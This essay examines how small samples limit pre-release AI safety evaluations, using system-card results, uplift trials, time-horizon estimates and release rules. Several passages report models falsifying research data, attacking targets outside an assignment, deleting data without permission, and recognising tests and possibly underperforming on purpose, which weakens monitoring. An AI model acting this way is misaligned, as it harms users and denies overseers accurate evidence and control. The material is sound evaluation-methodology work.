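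Littlewood and Strigini had made the same point about ordinary software, whose reliability is always relative to a particular environment. The same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and they knew of no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in a different one.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a population broad enough that any input a model might receive in use has at least a small probability of appearing. This makes w finite, but it can still be enormous. If w is one million, showing that a model fails on fewer than one in 1,000 real prompts would require showing a test failure rate below one in a billion. By the rule of three, that would take three billion test prompts without a failure. Ordinary sampling can't provide that many, which is one reason for developing methods that estimate very small probabilities.

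A more practical option is to draw the test prompts from past use or a small trial release, as Jones and colleagues propose. This works best for harms that arise in everyday use and change slowly. Attackers adapt their prompts to each new model, and users give more capable models new kinds of work, so even a large sample of last year's requests may contain few of the prompts that the next model will fail on.

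## How small are the samples behind assessments made before release?

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a report on the evaluations it ran beforehand. Two recent examples are OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Both developers ran very small evaluations as well as some very large ones.

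| Evaluation | Items and runs | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: errors in published laboratory protocols (Astra) | 108 questions | 45.4%; threshold 54% | 35.8–55.2% |
| Biology: hands-on laboratory knowledge (Astra) | 60 questions | 90.0%; threshold 80% | 79.5–96.2% |
| Biology: long virology tasks (Mythos 5.1) | 2 tasks | 0.81 and 0.87; threshold 0.80 | – |
| Cyber: software like that in internal systems (Astra) | 22 targets | 10 exploited | 24.4–67.8% |
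| Cyber: long attack scenarios (Astra) | 10 challenges, several runs each | 9 solved at least once | 55.5–99.7% |
| Cyber: Firefox crashes (Mythos 5.1) | 50 crash categories, 5 runs each | 245 of 250 runs | – |
| AI research: bugs in real experiments (Astra) | 41 bugs | 78.0% | 62.4–89.4% |
| AI research: capability index (Mythos 5.1) | 46 benchmarks | 161.98 | 158.20–169.00 |
| Misaligned behaviour: attacks outside the assignment (Astra) | 499 simulations | 60 | 9.3–15.2% |
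| Misaligned behaviour: falsified research data (Astra) | 1 task, 10,000 runs | 17 | 0.10–0.27% |
| Misaligned behaviour: serious overreach in coding work (Astra) | 54,218 tasks | 34 | 0.04–0.09% |

The interval for the capability index is Anthropic's own. The others are exact Clopper-Pearson intervals, which treat every item or run as independent. A dash means the published details are too sparse, or the runs too closely related, to use that formula.

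Neither developer reports uncertainty consistently. OpenAI gives 95% intervals for its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and of deliberate underperformance, but gives none in the text for its biology and cyber scores. Anthropic gives bootstrap intervals for a multiple-choice virology test and a margin of error for its rates of harmless responses.

### Scores near a threshold

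OpenAI uses four biology tests to judge whether a model could give a novice meaningful help with a known biological threat. Astra scored above the threshold on three of them and below it on the protocol test. The protocol test has only 108 questions, so the interval around Astra's score of 45.4% includes the threshold of 54%. On the test of hands-on knowledge, the interval around its score of 90% barely includes the threshold of 80%.

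These two scores count every refusal as a correct answer, because a model may know an answer it declines to give. Without this adjustment, which adds 16 refusals or partial refusals, Astra's score is 38 out of 60, or 63.3%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra on other biology questions, instead leaves refused questions out of the calculation. That rule would give a score of 38 out of 44 here, or 86%. The choice of rule changes the score by up to 27 points, more than the sampling error does, and only the unadjusted score is below the threshold.

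The thresholds are uncertain too. For the protocol test, OpenAI set the threshold at the 80th percentile of scores from 19 scientists. If they are a random sample of such scientists, a 95% interval for the true 80th percentile runs from the 12th-lowest score to the highest. Another test used 12 experts. There is a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that 12 randomly chosen experts would all score below the true 80th percentile, so even their best score is not a reliable upper limit for that percentile. If the experts and the model answered the same questions, luck in the choice of questions matters less in these comparisons than the intervals suggest.

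OpenAI has a separate set of tests for a higher danger level, at which a model could help experts develop new threats. In one test, the model has to predict how mutations change the function of a protein, using measurements of 411 mutations. Astra's best score was 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60 that OpenAI based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts. All 411 mutations are in the same protein, so the score is weak evidence of how well Astra would do on other proteins.

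Anthropic's two long virology tasks are also too few to show how much scores vary from task to task, and Mythos 5.1 exceeded the threshold by only 0.01 on one of them. Small differences between models' scores can easily change. On an older version of Anthropic's multiple-choice virology test, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful.

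### Many runs of a few tasks

Small cyber evaluations can still reveal large differences between models. Of the 22 targets in OpenAI's test, Astra exploited 10 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited one. Both models faced the same targets, so Astra exploited at least nine that Sol did not. Even if Sol's single success was on a target that Astra failed to exploit, an exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.012.

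The results within each category are much less certain. Astra exploited four of five runtimes (programs that execute other code), five of 14 file parsers and one of three network proxies. The exact 95% confidence intervals for these success rates are 28% to 99%, 13% to 65% and 1% to 91%. They overlap too much to show which kind of software is most at risk.

When a test has only a few very hard challenges, failing all of them can also be weak evidence that a model lacks the ability to solve them. The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges and reported that Astra solved none of the seven in the hardest class. At 95% confidence, that result is consistent with a success rate of up to 35% on such challenges.

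Counting runs can make an evaluation seem larger than it is. In Anthropic's Firefox test, the model received 50 categories of crash and had to turn one into a working exploit. Each of the 250 runs started from an assigned category, but the model also had to choose which crash to develop. Many of the 245 successful runs may therefore have exploited the same few bugs. Treating the runs as independent gives an interval of 95% to 99% for the success rate, but that range is not a reliable estimate for new bugs.

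The scoring rule also affects the results. Both developers used ExploitBench, which has 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI gives full credit for a vulnerability if any of five attempts achieves complete control, and Astra scored 100%. Anthropic also counts individual runs, and Mythos 5.1 achieved complete control in 222 of 410, or 54%. A model with a 54% chance on every attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts 98% of the time. The 100% and 54% figures therefore don't show that Astra is better, and the developers also used different setups.

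In another test, Anthropic's models looked for vulnerabilities from about 830 starting points in open-source software. Mythos 5.1 achieved the top grade on 17, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on four. Anthropic calls this a step up in capability. The improvement over Opus 5 is statistically significant however much their successes overlap, but the improvement over Mythos 5 is not significant. Even if Mythos 5.1 succeeded everywhere that Mythos 5 did, its four additional successes would give a p-value of 0.125.

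### One network attack, ten attempts

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated computer network. In April 2026 it reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and in May that a newer version had done so in six of ten.

The success rate doubled from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10, but the exact 95% intervals are 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the second. Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly by calculating how often chance would divide the nine successes between the versions at least this unevenly. Of the 167,960 ways to choose which nine of the 20 attempts succeed, 62,120 give a 3–6 split or a more uneven one, in either direction, so the p-value is 0.37.

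A p-value this high does not show that the versions are equally good. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, there is about a 90% chance that the newer version is better at this exercise. With ten attempts per version, the test could only have detected a very large improvement. The older version succeeded three times, so the newer one would have needed nine successes for significance at the 5% level. Eight would have given a p-value of 0.07. Detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60% with 80% power takes about 40 attempts per version.

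Small changes in reliability at each step also greatly affect the chance of finishing the whole exercise. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% chance of finishing would require a 96.3% chance of success on each step, and a 60% chance would require 98.4%. Recording how far each attempt got would therefore be more informative than recording only whether it finished.

Repeating an exercise averages out the variation between runs, but evaluators can't estimate from a single exercise how much results vary from one exercise to another. A model that completed one exercise in all ten attempts might still fail every time on a network with different defences.

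### Large samples of misaligned behaviour

Tests of misaligned behaviour often use larger samples, because software can simulate the situation and grade the outcome. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran one simulated research task 10,000 times, and Astra falsified data in 17 of the runs. The interval for that rate, 0.10% to 0.27%, is narrow, but it applies only to that task, and Apollo used only six test environments in all.

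A small change to a scenario can affect the result far more than thousands of additional runs. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulations (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500 (0.4%). The 95% intervals for the two rates are far apart.

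OpenAI also tried to sample from actual use. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra and Sol each continue them in a simulation, and used an automated monitor to flag serious overreach, such as deleting data without permission. The monitor raised 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, so Astra had 53% fewer. Treating the two counts as independent gives an interval of about 30% to 69% for the reduction. Because the behaviour is rare, the comparison rests on 107 flags even with 54,218 tasks. OpenAI cautions that the results are more informative about internal use than public use.

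For some evaluations in which a model showed no bad behavior, OpenAI's text gives a percentage without the number of runs. In one, Astra never attacked a decoy system placed near a very difficult cyber task, whereas Sol did so in 55.4% of runs. Readers can't work out how high Astra's true attack rate could be without knowing how many runs there were. OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect such limits elsewhere.

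Small counts also affect tests of the monitors that developers use to catch misbehaviour. For some of these tests, OpenAI omits a result as unreliable if there were fewer than three instances of the behaviour to detect. But if there are only three and a monitor catches them all, the exact 95% confidence interval for its detection rate still runs from 29% to 100%.

Large samples don't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. In 50.6% of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Given this awareness and the short time available, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

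### Time horizons and few long tasks

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, summarises how well a model handles long tasks with a *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model would complete half the time. METR has models attempt tasks of many lengths and fits a curve of this kind:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

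Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The curve comes from item response theory, with task length in place of difficulty. METR uses the bootstrap to get an interval, refitting the curve to many resampled sets of tasks.

The method works well when many tasks are close to the model's horizon, but only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. If a model's horizon is 16 hours and β is 0.6, it has a 97% chance of completing a 15-minute task. Such a task provides only about a tenth as much Fisher information about the horizon as a 16-hour task does. A model with a long horizon passes most of the short tasks, so the estimate of its horizon depends heavily on a few long ones and on the assumed shape of the curve.

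Suppose a model completes 80% of four-hour tasks. Its horizon is 13 hours if β is 0.8, 20 hours if β is 0.6, and 44 hours if β is 0.4. Results on long tasks would show which β is right, but the set has only five such tasks, too few for a precise estimate. A model with a 50% chance on each could easily pass as few as one or as many as four. If METR randomly drew 228 tasks from the original set with replacement, the number of long ones would typically vary between about one and ten.

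The 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is about 6.5 times the lower, or about 2.7 doublings. If time horizons double every four months, the interval covers nearly 11 months of progress. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

An interval from resampled tasks doesn't account for errors that are the same in every resample, such as a mistake in how the curve is fitted. METR examined its fitting choices in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and a correction in March 2026 lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Resampling could not have revealed this error, though its effect was small compared with the interval for Mythos Preview.

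Newer models have made the shortage of long tasks worse. METR described its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. Its findings on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published in September, contain no time horizon. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests itself. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

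Time horizons are easier to measure when long tasks aren't needed. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra, without writing out any reasoning, could solve competition mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

### How wide is the interval for a capability index?

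Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single index to track its models' progress. To calculate an interval for each model's score, it refits the index 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks, and takes the middle 95% of the results. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 and Mythos 5 scored 159.46, and each score lies within the other's interval. This method may make the intervals too narrow.

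Subsets this large overlap heavily, so the results vary less than they would with entirely new benchmarks. For a plain average, drawing a fraction f without replacement gives a spread of

sqrt((1 − f)/f) × standard error.

With f = 0.8, this is half the standard error. The index is not a plain average, but a similar reduction is likely. If so, an interval for capability beyond the chosen benchmarks should be about twice as wide. With only 100 refits, the ends of the interval also depend on the two or three most extreme results on each side.

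### Trials with people

A model's answers to biology questions do not directly show how much it would help someone in a laboratory. An *uplift study* measures this by comparing people who have access to a model with people who don't. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define uplift as the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people with only ordinary tools such as web search. They argue that existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have too few participants, and that some lack a proper control group.

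In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks in a laboratory. Four of the 77 people with access to a language model (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 2.8.

Because so few people completed all the core tasks, the researchers also fitted a Bayesian model to the results of the individual tasks. In this analysis, access to a language model made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The completion rates differed in the opposite direction because they ignore the many partial successes included in this estimate. Both results are compatible with no effect, a modest reduction or a doubling.

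The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect on completion rates. With 76 or 77 people in each group and 6.6% of the unaided group succeeding, it would have had 80% power only if the aided group's success rate were about 22% or higher. If the model had doubled the success rate, the trial would have had little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference.

Whether the trial rules out a material effect therefore depends on how large an effect must be to count as material. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend choosing the smallest effect of concern in advance, such as a fivefold uplift, and recruiting enough people to detect it with 95% power. From a starting success rate of 6.6%, detecting a fivefold increase would take only about 105 people in total, but detecting a doubling would take about 1,050.

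Vaccaro and colleagues also advise researchers not to treat a non-significant difference as evidence of safety. They recommend an *equivalence test*, which supports a claim of safety only if the data rule out effects beyond limits set in advance. The interval for the typical task excludes a fivefold uplift but not a doubling. The participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial provides little evidence about the uplift from current models.

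Vaccaro and colleagues also propose treating an infinite uplift ratio, which occurs when nobody in the control group succeeds, as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new capability. This would work badly in small studies. If 5% of unaided people can do the task, a control group of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no successes. A few successes in the aided group would then suggest a new capability even if the model made no difference.

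Developers also rely on much smaller groups of experts. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, experts rated how much the model helped them plan a catastrophic scenario, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. The median rating is 3 and the mean is 2. Replacing the third expert could raise the mean by a point or more.

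In another exercise, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the others. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model largely made up for the other three biologists' lack of expertise.

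Five teams can't provide strong evidence for or against that conclusion. Even if the specialists were no better than the others, their two teams would take the top two places 10% of the time, because there are ten possible pairs. A rank test therefore could not reach the usual 5% significance level, whatever the outcome. The exercise is more useful for identifying the kinds of mistake the model makes. For example, the specialists noticed that combining several resistance genes has a drawback, which the model had not mentioned.

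### Why are the samples so small?

Hard test items require experts, who are scarce. Each of the 41 bugs in OpenAI's debugging test had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and collecting more means waiting for more such bugs or searching old records for them. Experts also have to supervise some of the most important tests. When OpenAI assessed Astra's cyber capabilities, it had specialists watch the model attack a browser and the core of an operating system. Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working browser exploit. The specialists then found that the version of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release.

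Some tests also need a lot of computing time. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, each attempt could take up to 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor, so eight attempts under each of five conditions could take up to 960 hours for one model. All 40 attempts use the same set of 1,000 protein sequences, so they don't show how the model would do on a different prediction task.

Developers also need to keep test items secret, because a model may learn public questions or solutions in training. On one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability, recalled a different known one and used that instead. OpenAI responded by building a new version from vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended, so it could use only those from June to August 2026. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to add items or check the results, and OpenAI withholds the names of software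 with flaws that may still be unpatched.

Outside testers often have little time. Apollo had access to Astra for three days, but had high-speed access to a version that showed its reasoning for only two. It completed tens of thousands of runs, so the short access probably limited the variety of scenarios more than the number of runs. The UK AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of whether monitors can catch Astra misbehaving during long tasks. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days.

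A large trial with people can't fit into the schedule of a pre-release assessment. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, such a trial can take months to plan, run and analyse, while new models appear much more often. They suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, based on past trials. But each trial supplies only one or a few data points, so the predictions would be unreliable until researchers had run many trials.

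Frequent changes to the tests prevent evidence from accumulating. OpenAI is replacing two of its biology tests and may drop two more because models now score very high on them, and it has retired several cyber tests. It makes sense to drop a test that nearly every model passes, but each replacement starts with few items, few human scores for setting a threshold and few earlier models for comparison.

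## How should a release decision allow for a small sample?

Suppose a developer decides that a capability is dangerous if a model succeeds in at least 20% of attempts at some task, such as breaking into a protected network. The evaluators make ten attempts with a new model, and all ten fail. The score of 0% is far below the threshold, but the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate, calculated as for a clean safety test, is

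1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 25.9%.

Ten failures in ten attempts don't rule out the capability. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row. It takes 14 straight failures to bring that probability below 5%. If one attempt had succeeded, the evaluators would need 22 attempts in total to get the 95% upper bound on the success rate below 20%.

### Comparing the score or the upper bound with the threshold

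The developer could release the model if its score is below the threshold, or only if the upper bound is also below the threshold. The table shows how often each rule leads to the wrong decision for two hypothetical models, a dangerous one that succeeds 20% of the time and an acceptable one that succeeds 5%.

| Attempts | Compared with 20% | Most successes allowed | Chance of releasing the dangerous model | Chance of holding back the acceptable model |
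|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Score | 1 | 38% | 9% |
| 10 | Upper bound | Release not possible | 0% | 100% |
| 30 | Score | 5 | 43% | 0.3% |
| 30 | Upper bound | 2 | 4% | 19% |
| 100 | Score | 19 | 46% | Under 0.1% |
| 100 | Upper bound | 13 | 5% | Under 0.1% |

If the developer looks only at the score, it will release a model exactly at the 20% threshold almost half the time. More attempts don't help with such a model, because its score is about as likely to land below 20% as above it, but they do help catch models well above the threshold. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would be released 15% of the time with ten attempts and 1% of the time with 100.

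If the release decision uses the upper bound, a model at or above the threshold has at most a 5% chance of being released. Small evaluations then cause acceptable models to be held back instead, and with ten attempts no result is good enough for release. The developer has to show that the model is below the threshold, and so has a reason to pay for more attempts.

A third rule would allow release unless the lower bound is above 20%, which puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is dangerous. With ten attempts, at least five would have to succeed to stop the release, and a model that succeeds 30% of the time would reach five only 15% of the time. Under this rule, a developer in a hurry would do best to test as little as possible, because a single attempt could not stop a release even if it succeeded.

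### Weighing an unsafe release against a needless delay

How much proof to demand depends on what each mistake would cost. Kaur derives a rule from the *loss ratio* L, the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Releasing the model is the better choice if

P(unsafe) × cost of unsafe release ≤ P(safe) × cost of needless delay.

Dividing both sides by P(safe) and by the cost of an unsafe release shows that the odds of the model being unsafe must be no higher than 1/L. Those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the test result (unsafe to safe). The developer should therefore release the model only if

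likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds).

If an unsafe release would be 100 times as costly as a delay and the prior odds are even, the likelihood ratio has to be 0.01 or less. For a clean result, this requires at least

ln(L × prior odds) / ln[(1 − safe rate)/(1 − unsafe rate)]

prompts. With an unsafe failure rate of 1% and a safe one of 0.5%, that is 915 prompts. With 0.1% and 0.05%, it is 9,204. The 520 prompts of AdvBench would give a likelihood ratio of 0.073 for the first pair of rates, which is enough only if the loss ratio is below about 14.

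The prior makes a very large difference. The next table keeps the loss ratio at 100 and varies only how likely the developer thought it was, before the test, that the model was unsafe.

| Prior probability of being unsafe | Clean prompts needed, 1% against 0.5% | Clean prompts needed, 0.1% against 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 21 |
| 10% | 478 | 4,813 |
| 50% | 915 | 9,204 |
| 90% | 1,351 | 13,595 |

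Under this rule, a developer who is 99% sure that its model is safe hardly needs to test it, and one who is slightly more sure doesn't need to test it at all. The rule uses only the product of the loss ratio and the prior odds, so a tenfold disagreement about either has the same effect. Kaur wants developers to publish both numbers with the result, which would at least let outsiders substitute their own. It would be safer still if someone other than the developer chose the prior.

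Requiring 915 prompts without a failure would also reject nearly every acceptable model, because a model with the acceptable failure rate of 0.5% would pass only 1% of the time. A larger test can allow some failures and still keep the likelihood ratio below 0.01. With 3,000 prompts, it can allow up to 15 failures, and the acceptable model would pass 57% of the time and the unsafe one about 0.2% of the time. Giving the acceptable model an 80% chance of passing takes roughly 4,800 prompts.

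Much of this difficulty comes from choosing two rates so close together. These rates are also hard to reconcile with a loss ratio of 100, because a model that fails half as often would do roughly half as much harm. If the safe rate is 0.01% instead of 0.5%, 463 prompts without a failure are enough to distinguish it from 1%, and a model with the safe rate would produce that result 95% of the time.

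A developer can also start with a limited release, which provides new data from real users. After 520 test prompts without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate corresponds to only about six failures in the first thousand uses. A limited release is still a poor strategy if a single failure could be catastrophic. And if the first users are all vetted customers, the developer learns little from their requests about what attackers would do.

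### Showing that a new model is no more dangerous than the last

Developers often justify a release by comparing the new model with one already in use. The fewer dangerous tasks both models are tested on, the more likely the comparison is to show no significant difference, even if the new model is more dangerous.

An *equivalence test* reverses this. The evaluator first chooses δ, the largest acceptable difference. One test then checks whether the data rule out a difference of δ or more in one direction, and a second test checks the other direction. With a 5% error allowance for each, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this procedure, known as *two one-sided tests*, for uplift trials.

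Suppose two models attempt the same 100 dangerous tasks. The new model alone succeeds on nine, the old one alone succeeds on seven, and they have the same result on the rest. The new model's score is two points higher, with a standard error of four points, so the difference is far from statistically significant. The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4.6 to 8.6 points. The models therefore pass as equivalent if the largest acceptable increase is ten points, but not if it is five.

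A release decision needs only an upper limit on the acceptable increase in dangerous capability, because a decrease is not a safety concern. Evaluators would need about 400 shared tasks for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of five points, assuming that the models are equally capable and disagree on 16% of tasks. With 30 tasks and identical scores, they could rule out only increases of more than 12 points. Evaluators have to base the limit on a judgement about harm. If they choose it to suit the number of tasks they have, the test no longer protects people from a harmful increase.

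Under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*), a model can count as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. Its developer is then exempt from some requirements, including evaluation by outside experts. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors.

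Taken literally, the condition on scores is very strict. If two equally capable models took ten unrelated benchmarks and never tied, the new one would fail the condition about 999 times in 1,000 by scoring higher on at least one benchmark. The code therefore lets developers ignore minor increases that don't materially increase the risk. But it sets no number for a negligible margin, and a developer could use a wide error bar as an excuse to ignore a real increase. An equivalence test with a stated limit would prevent that.

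### Safety margins and criteria fixed in advance

A *safety margin* means acting before the measured result reaches the danger level. In the example at the start of this section, the developer might hold back any model that scores 10% or more, although the capability becomes dangerous only at 20%. A model that truly succeeds 20% of the time would still score below 10% in 11% of evaluations with ten attempts, 4% with 30 and 0.2% with 100. A fixed margin therefore gives the least protection in the smallest evaluations, whereas an upper bound automatically widens the margin when there are fewer attempts.

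The margin also has to cover errors that the upper bound leaves out. The EU code mentions capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out what the model can do, and safeguards that someone circumvents. It also mentions the past accuracy of similar assessments, which a developer could use to set the margin. If the success rates of earlier models typically rose ten points once users had found better methods, the developer could add at least ten points to the upper bound.

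None of this works if the developer can choose the criteria after seeing the results. In one of OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, the score changed by up to 27 points depending on how refused questions were handled. Kaur recommends that developers register in advance which harms they will test for, what failure rates they want to detect, how they will choose the prompts, and what result would permit release. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep these plans in a secure register and have independent experts review them before anyone collects data. Approved auditors could then check that nobody had changed the criteria, while dangerous details in the plans stayed confidential.

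The release decision also needs a rule for retesting, because a developer whose model fails a test will usually try to fix it and test it again, as the EU code requires when a risk is unacceptable. Suppose the developer requires 14 attempts without a success. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would pass one such test 4.4% of the time. If the fixes don't work and the developer tests up to three times, the model has a 12.6% chance of passing at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer would have to require 19 attempts without a success in each test. Each round also needs new tasks, because a fix may work only on the tasks that led to it.

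### When many small evaluations are read together

An assessment usually covers several dangers, and the more evaluations it includes, the greater the chance that at least one gives a wrong result. Suppose a developer runs ten independent evaluations with 30 attempts each and requires the upper bound on the success rate to be below 20% in every one. A model with an acceptable success rate of 5% on all ten would still have an 88% chance of failing at least one. With 100 attempts per evaluation, this would almost never happen.

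False alarms accumulate in the same way when evaluators look for significant increases over an earlier model. If nothing has changed, 20 independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The standard remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. But this makes real dangers much easier to miss. With 20 tests, an increase that a test would have detected 80% of the time without the correction is detected only 41% of the time with it.

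Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm, the opposite of the usual priority in behavioural science. They therefore want lenient corrections, with corrected and uncorrected p-values published side by side. But their target of 95% power with a 5% significance level only makes the two mistakes equally likely. An evaluator who considers a miss worse can also lower the threshold for raising an alarm. In a one-sided test with 80% power, accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% cuts the rate of misses from 20% to 5% with the same number of items. The evaluator could then investigate each alarm with a larger test.

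Results from small evaluations of the same danger can be combined. If a model fails all ten attempts at each of five hacking tasks, each result alone is consistent with a success rate as high as 26%. Pooling the 50 failed attempts lowers that upper bound to 5.8%. The lower bound applies to the average over the five tasks, so the rate on any one of them could still be far higher. Averaging across different dangers would be a mistake for the same reason. A model that is harmless in nine areas and dangerous in the tenth would have a reassuring average.

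### What does official guidance recommend?

NIST's guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented an initial public draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft describes preliminary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST also expects to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation.

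In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, published advice that builds on this draft. *Best Practice* is mainly for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It recommends a power analysis "where possible" to choose the number of items, several runs per item, and a standard error or interval with every result. It does not cover how to interpret results, and it leaves out red teaming, agent evaluations, trials with people, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Many of the smallest samples in pre-release assessments come from these kinds of evaluation.

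Some of the network's advice leaves fewer items for the final score, which is a problem for anyone with a small sample. The network recommends that evaluators try out a handful of items by hand, use 70–80% of the full set to improve prompts and settings, and keep the other 20–30% for the final score, so that tuning doesn't inflate the score. With 30 items, this leaves six to nine for the final test. If the model failed all of them, the upper bound on its success rate would be 39% with six items or 28% with nine, compared with 10% if it failed all 30. The network calls this split a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items matters more.

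When testing for a dangerous capability with very few items, an evaluator could reasonably tune on all of them instead of holding some out for testing. Tuning on the test items makes the model look more capable than it is, which is the safer error when the purpose is to rule the capability out. The evaluator could then report that the model still failed, but would need to confirm a success on new items.

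The EU's AI Act goes further by placing legal duties on providers of the most advanced models. The code of practice is a voluntary way to meet those duties, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains, and providers that don't sign it must still comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

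A developer that signs the code makes several commitments that bear on small samples. It must define measurable levels of risk, apply them with a safety margin, and release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must set out these criteria at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Later, it must justify the release to the EU's AI Office, stating the size of the margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. However, the developer chooses the levels itself and can revise them if it records the changes.

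The code is much less definite about statistics. It requires evaluations to have "internal validity", meaning that their results are as accurate as possible and free from flaws of method. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code lists large enough samples, significance and statistical power among the ways a developer *may* show this. A developer could sign the code and still rely on ten attempts, if it could defend that number as rigorous and its safety margin as appropriate.

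The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1. It also requires developers to send the AI Office at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. Five examples help officials understand a test but are too few to check its grading. If the grader were wrong in 10% of cases, there would be a 59% chance that all five examples were graded correctly.

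### Is sampling error the main problem?

Adding items to an evaluation reduces sampling error but doesn't correct other errors, which may matter more. A model may fail a task because the evaluators used poor prompts or tools, then succeed when a determined user finds better ones. The tasks may be too artificial to predict what the model could do outside the test. The model may also recognise the test and deliberately underperform.

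Consider a model that would succeed at 30% of real attacks. An evaluator could give it a thousand easy quiz questions, whose average result is 25 points too high as an estimate of that rate, or ten realistic attacks with a bias of only five points. The typical total error is

sqrt(bias² + standard error²),

which is 25 points for the quiz and 15 for the ten attacks. The ten realistic tasks are more informative, even though their standard error is about nine times as large.

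Biases of this size are plausible. Researchers can't ask people to build real weapons, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting such a substitute if, for example, it predicts more than 25% of the variance in performance on similar tasks. At 25%, even a perfect measurement of the substitute would still leave the typical prediction error at sqrt(0.75), or 87%, of what it would be without the substitute.

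If an unsafe model can recognise the test, even a very large number of prompts may not be enough to justify release. In the earlier example, the unsafe model has a 20% chance of recognising the test, so the likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.2 however many prompts are used. With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, release requires a ratio of 0.01 or less. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this awareness is an open research problem.

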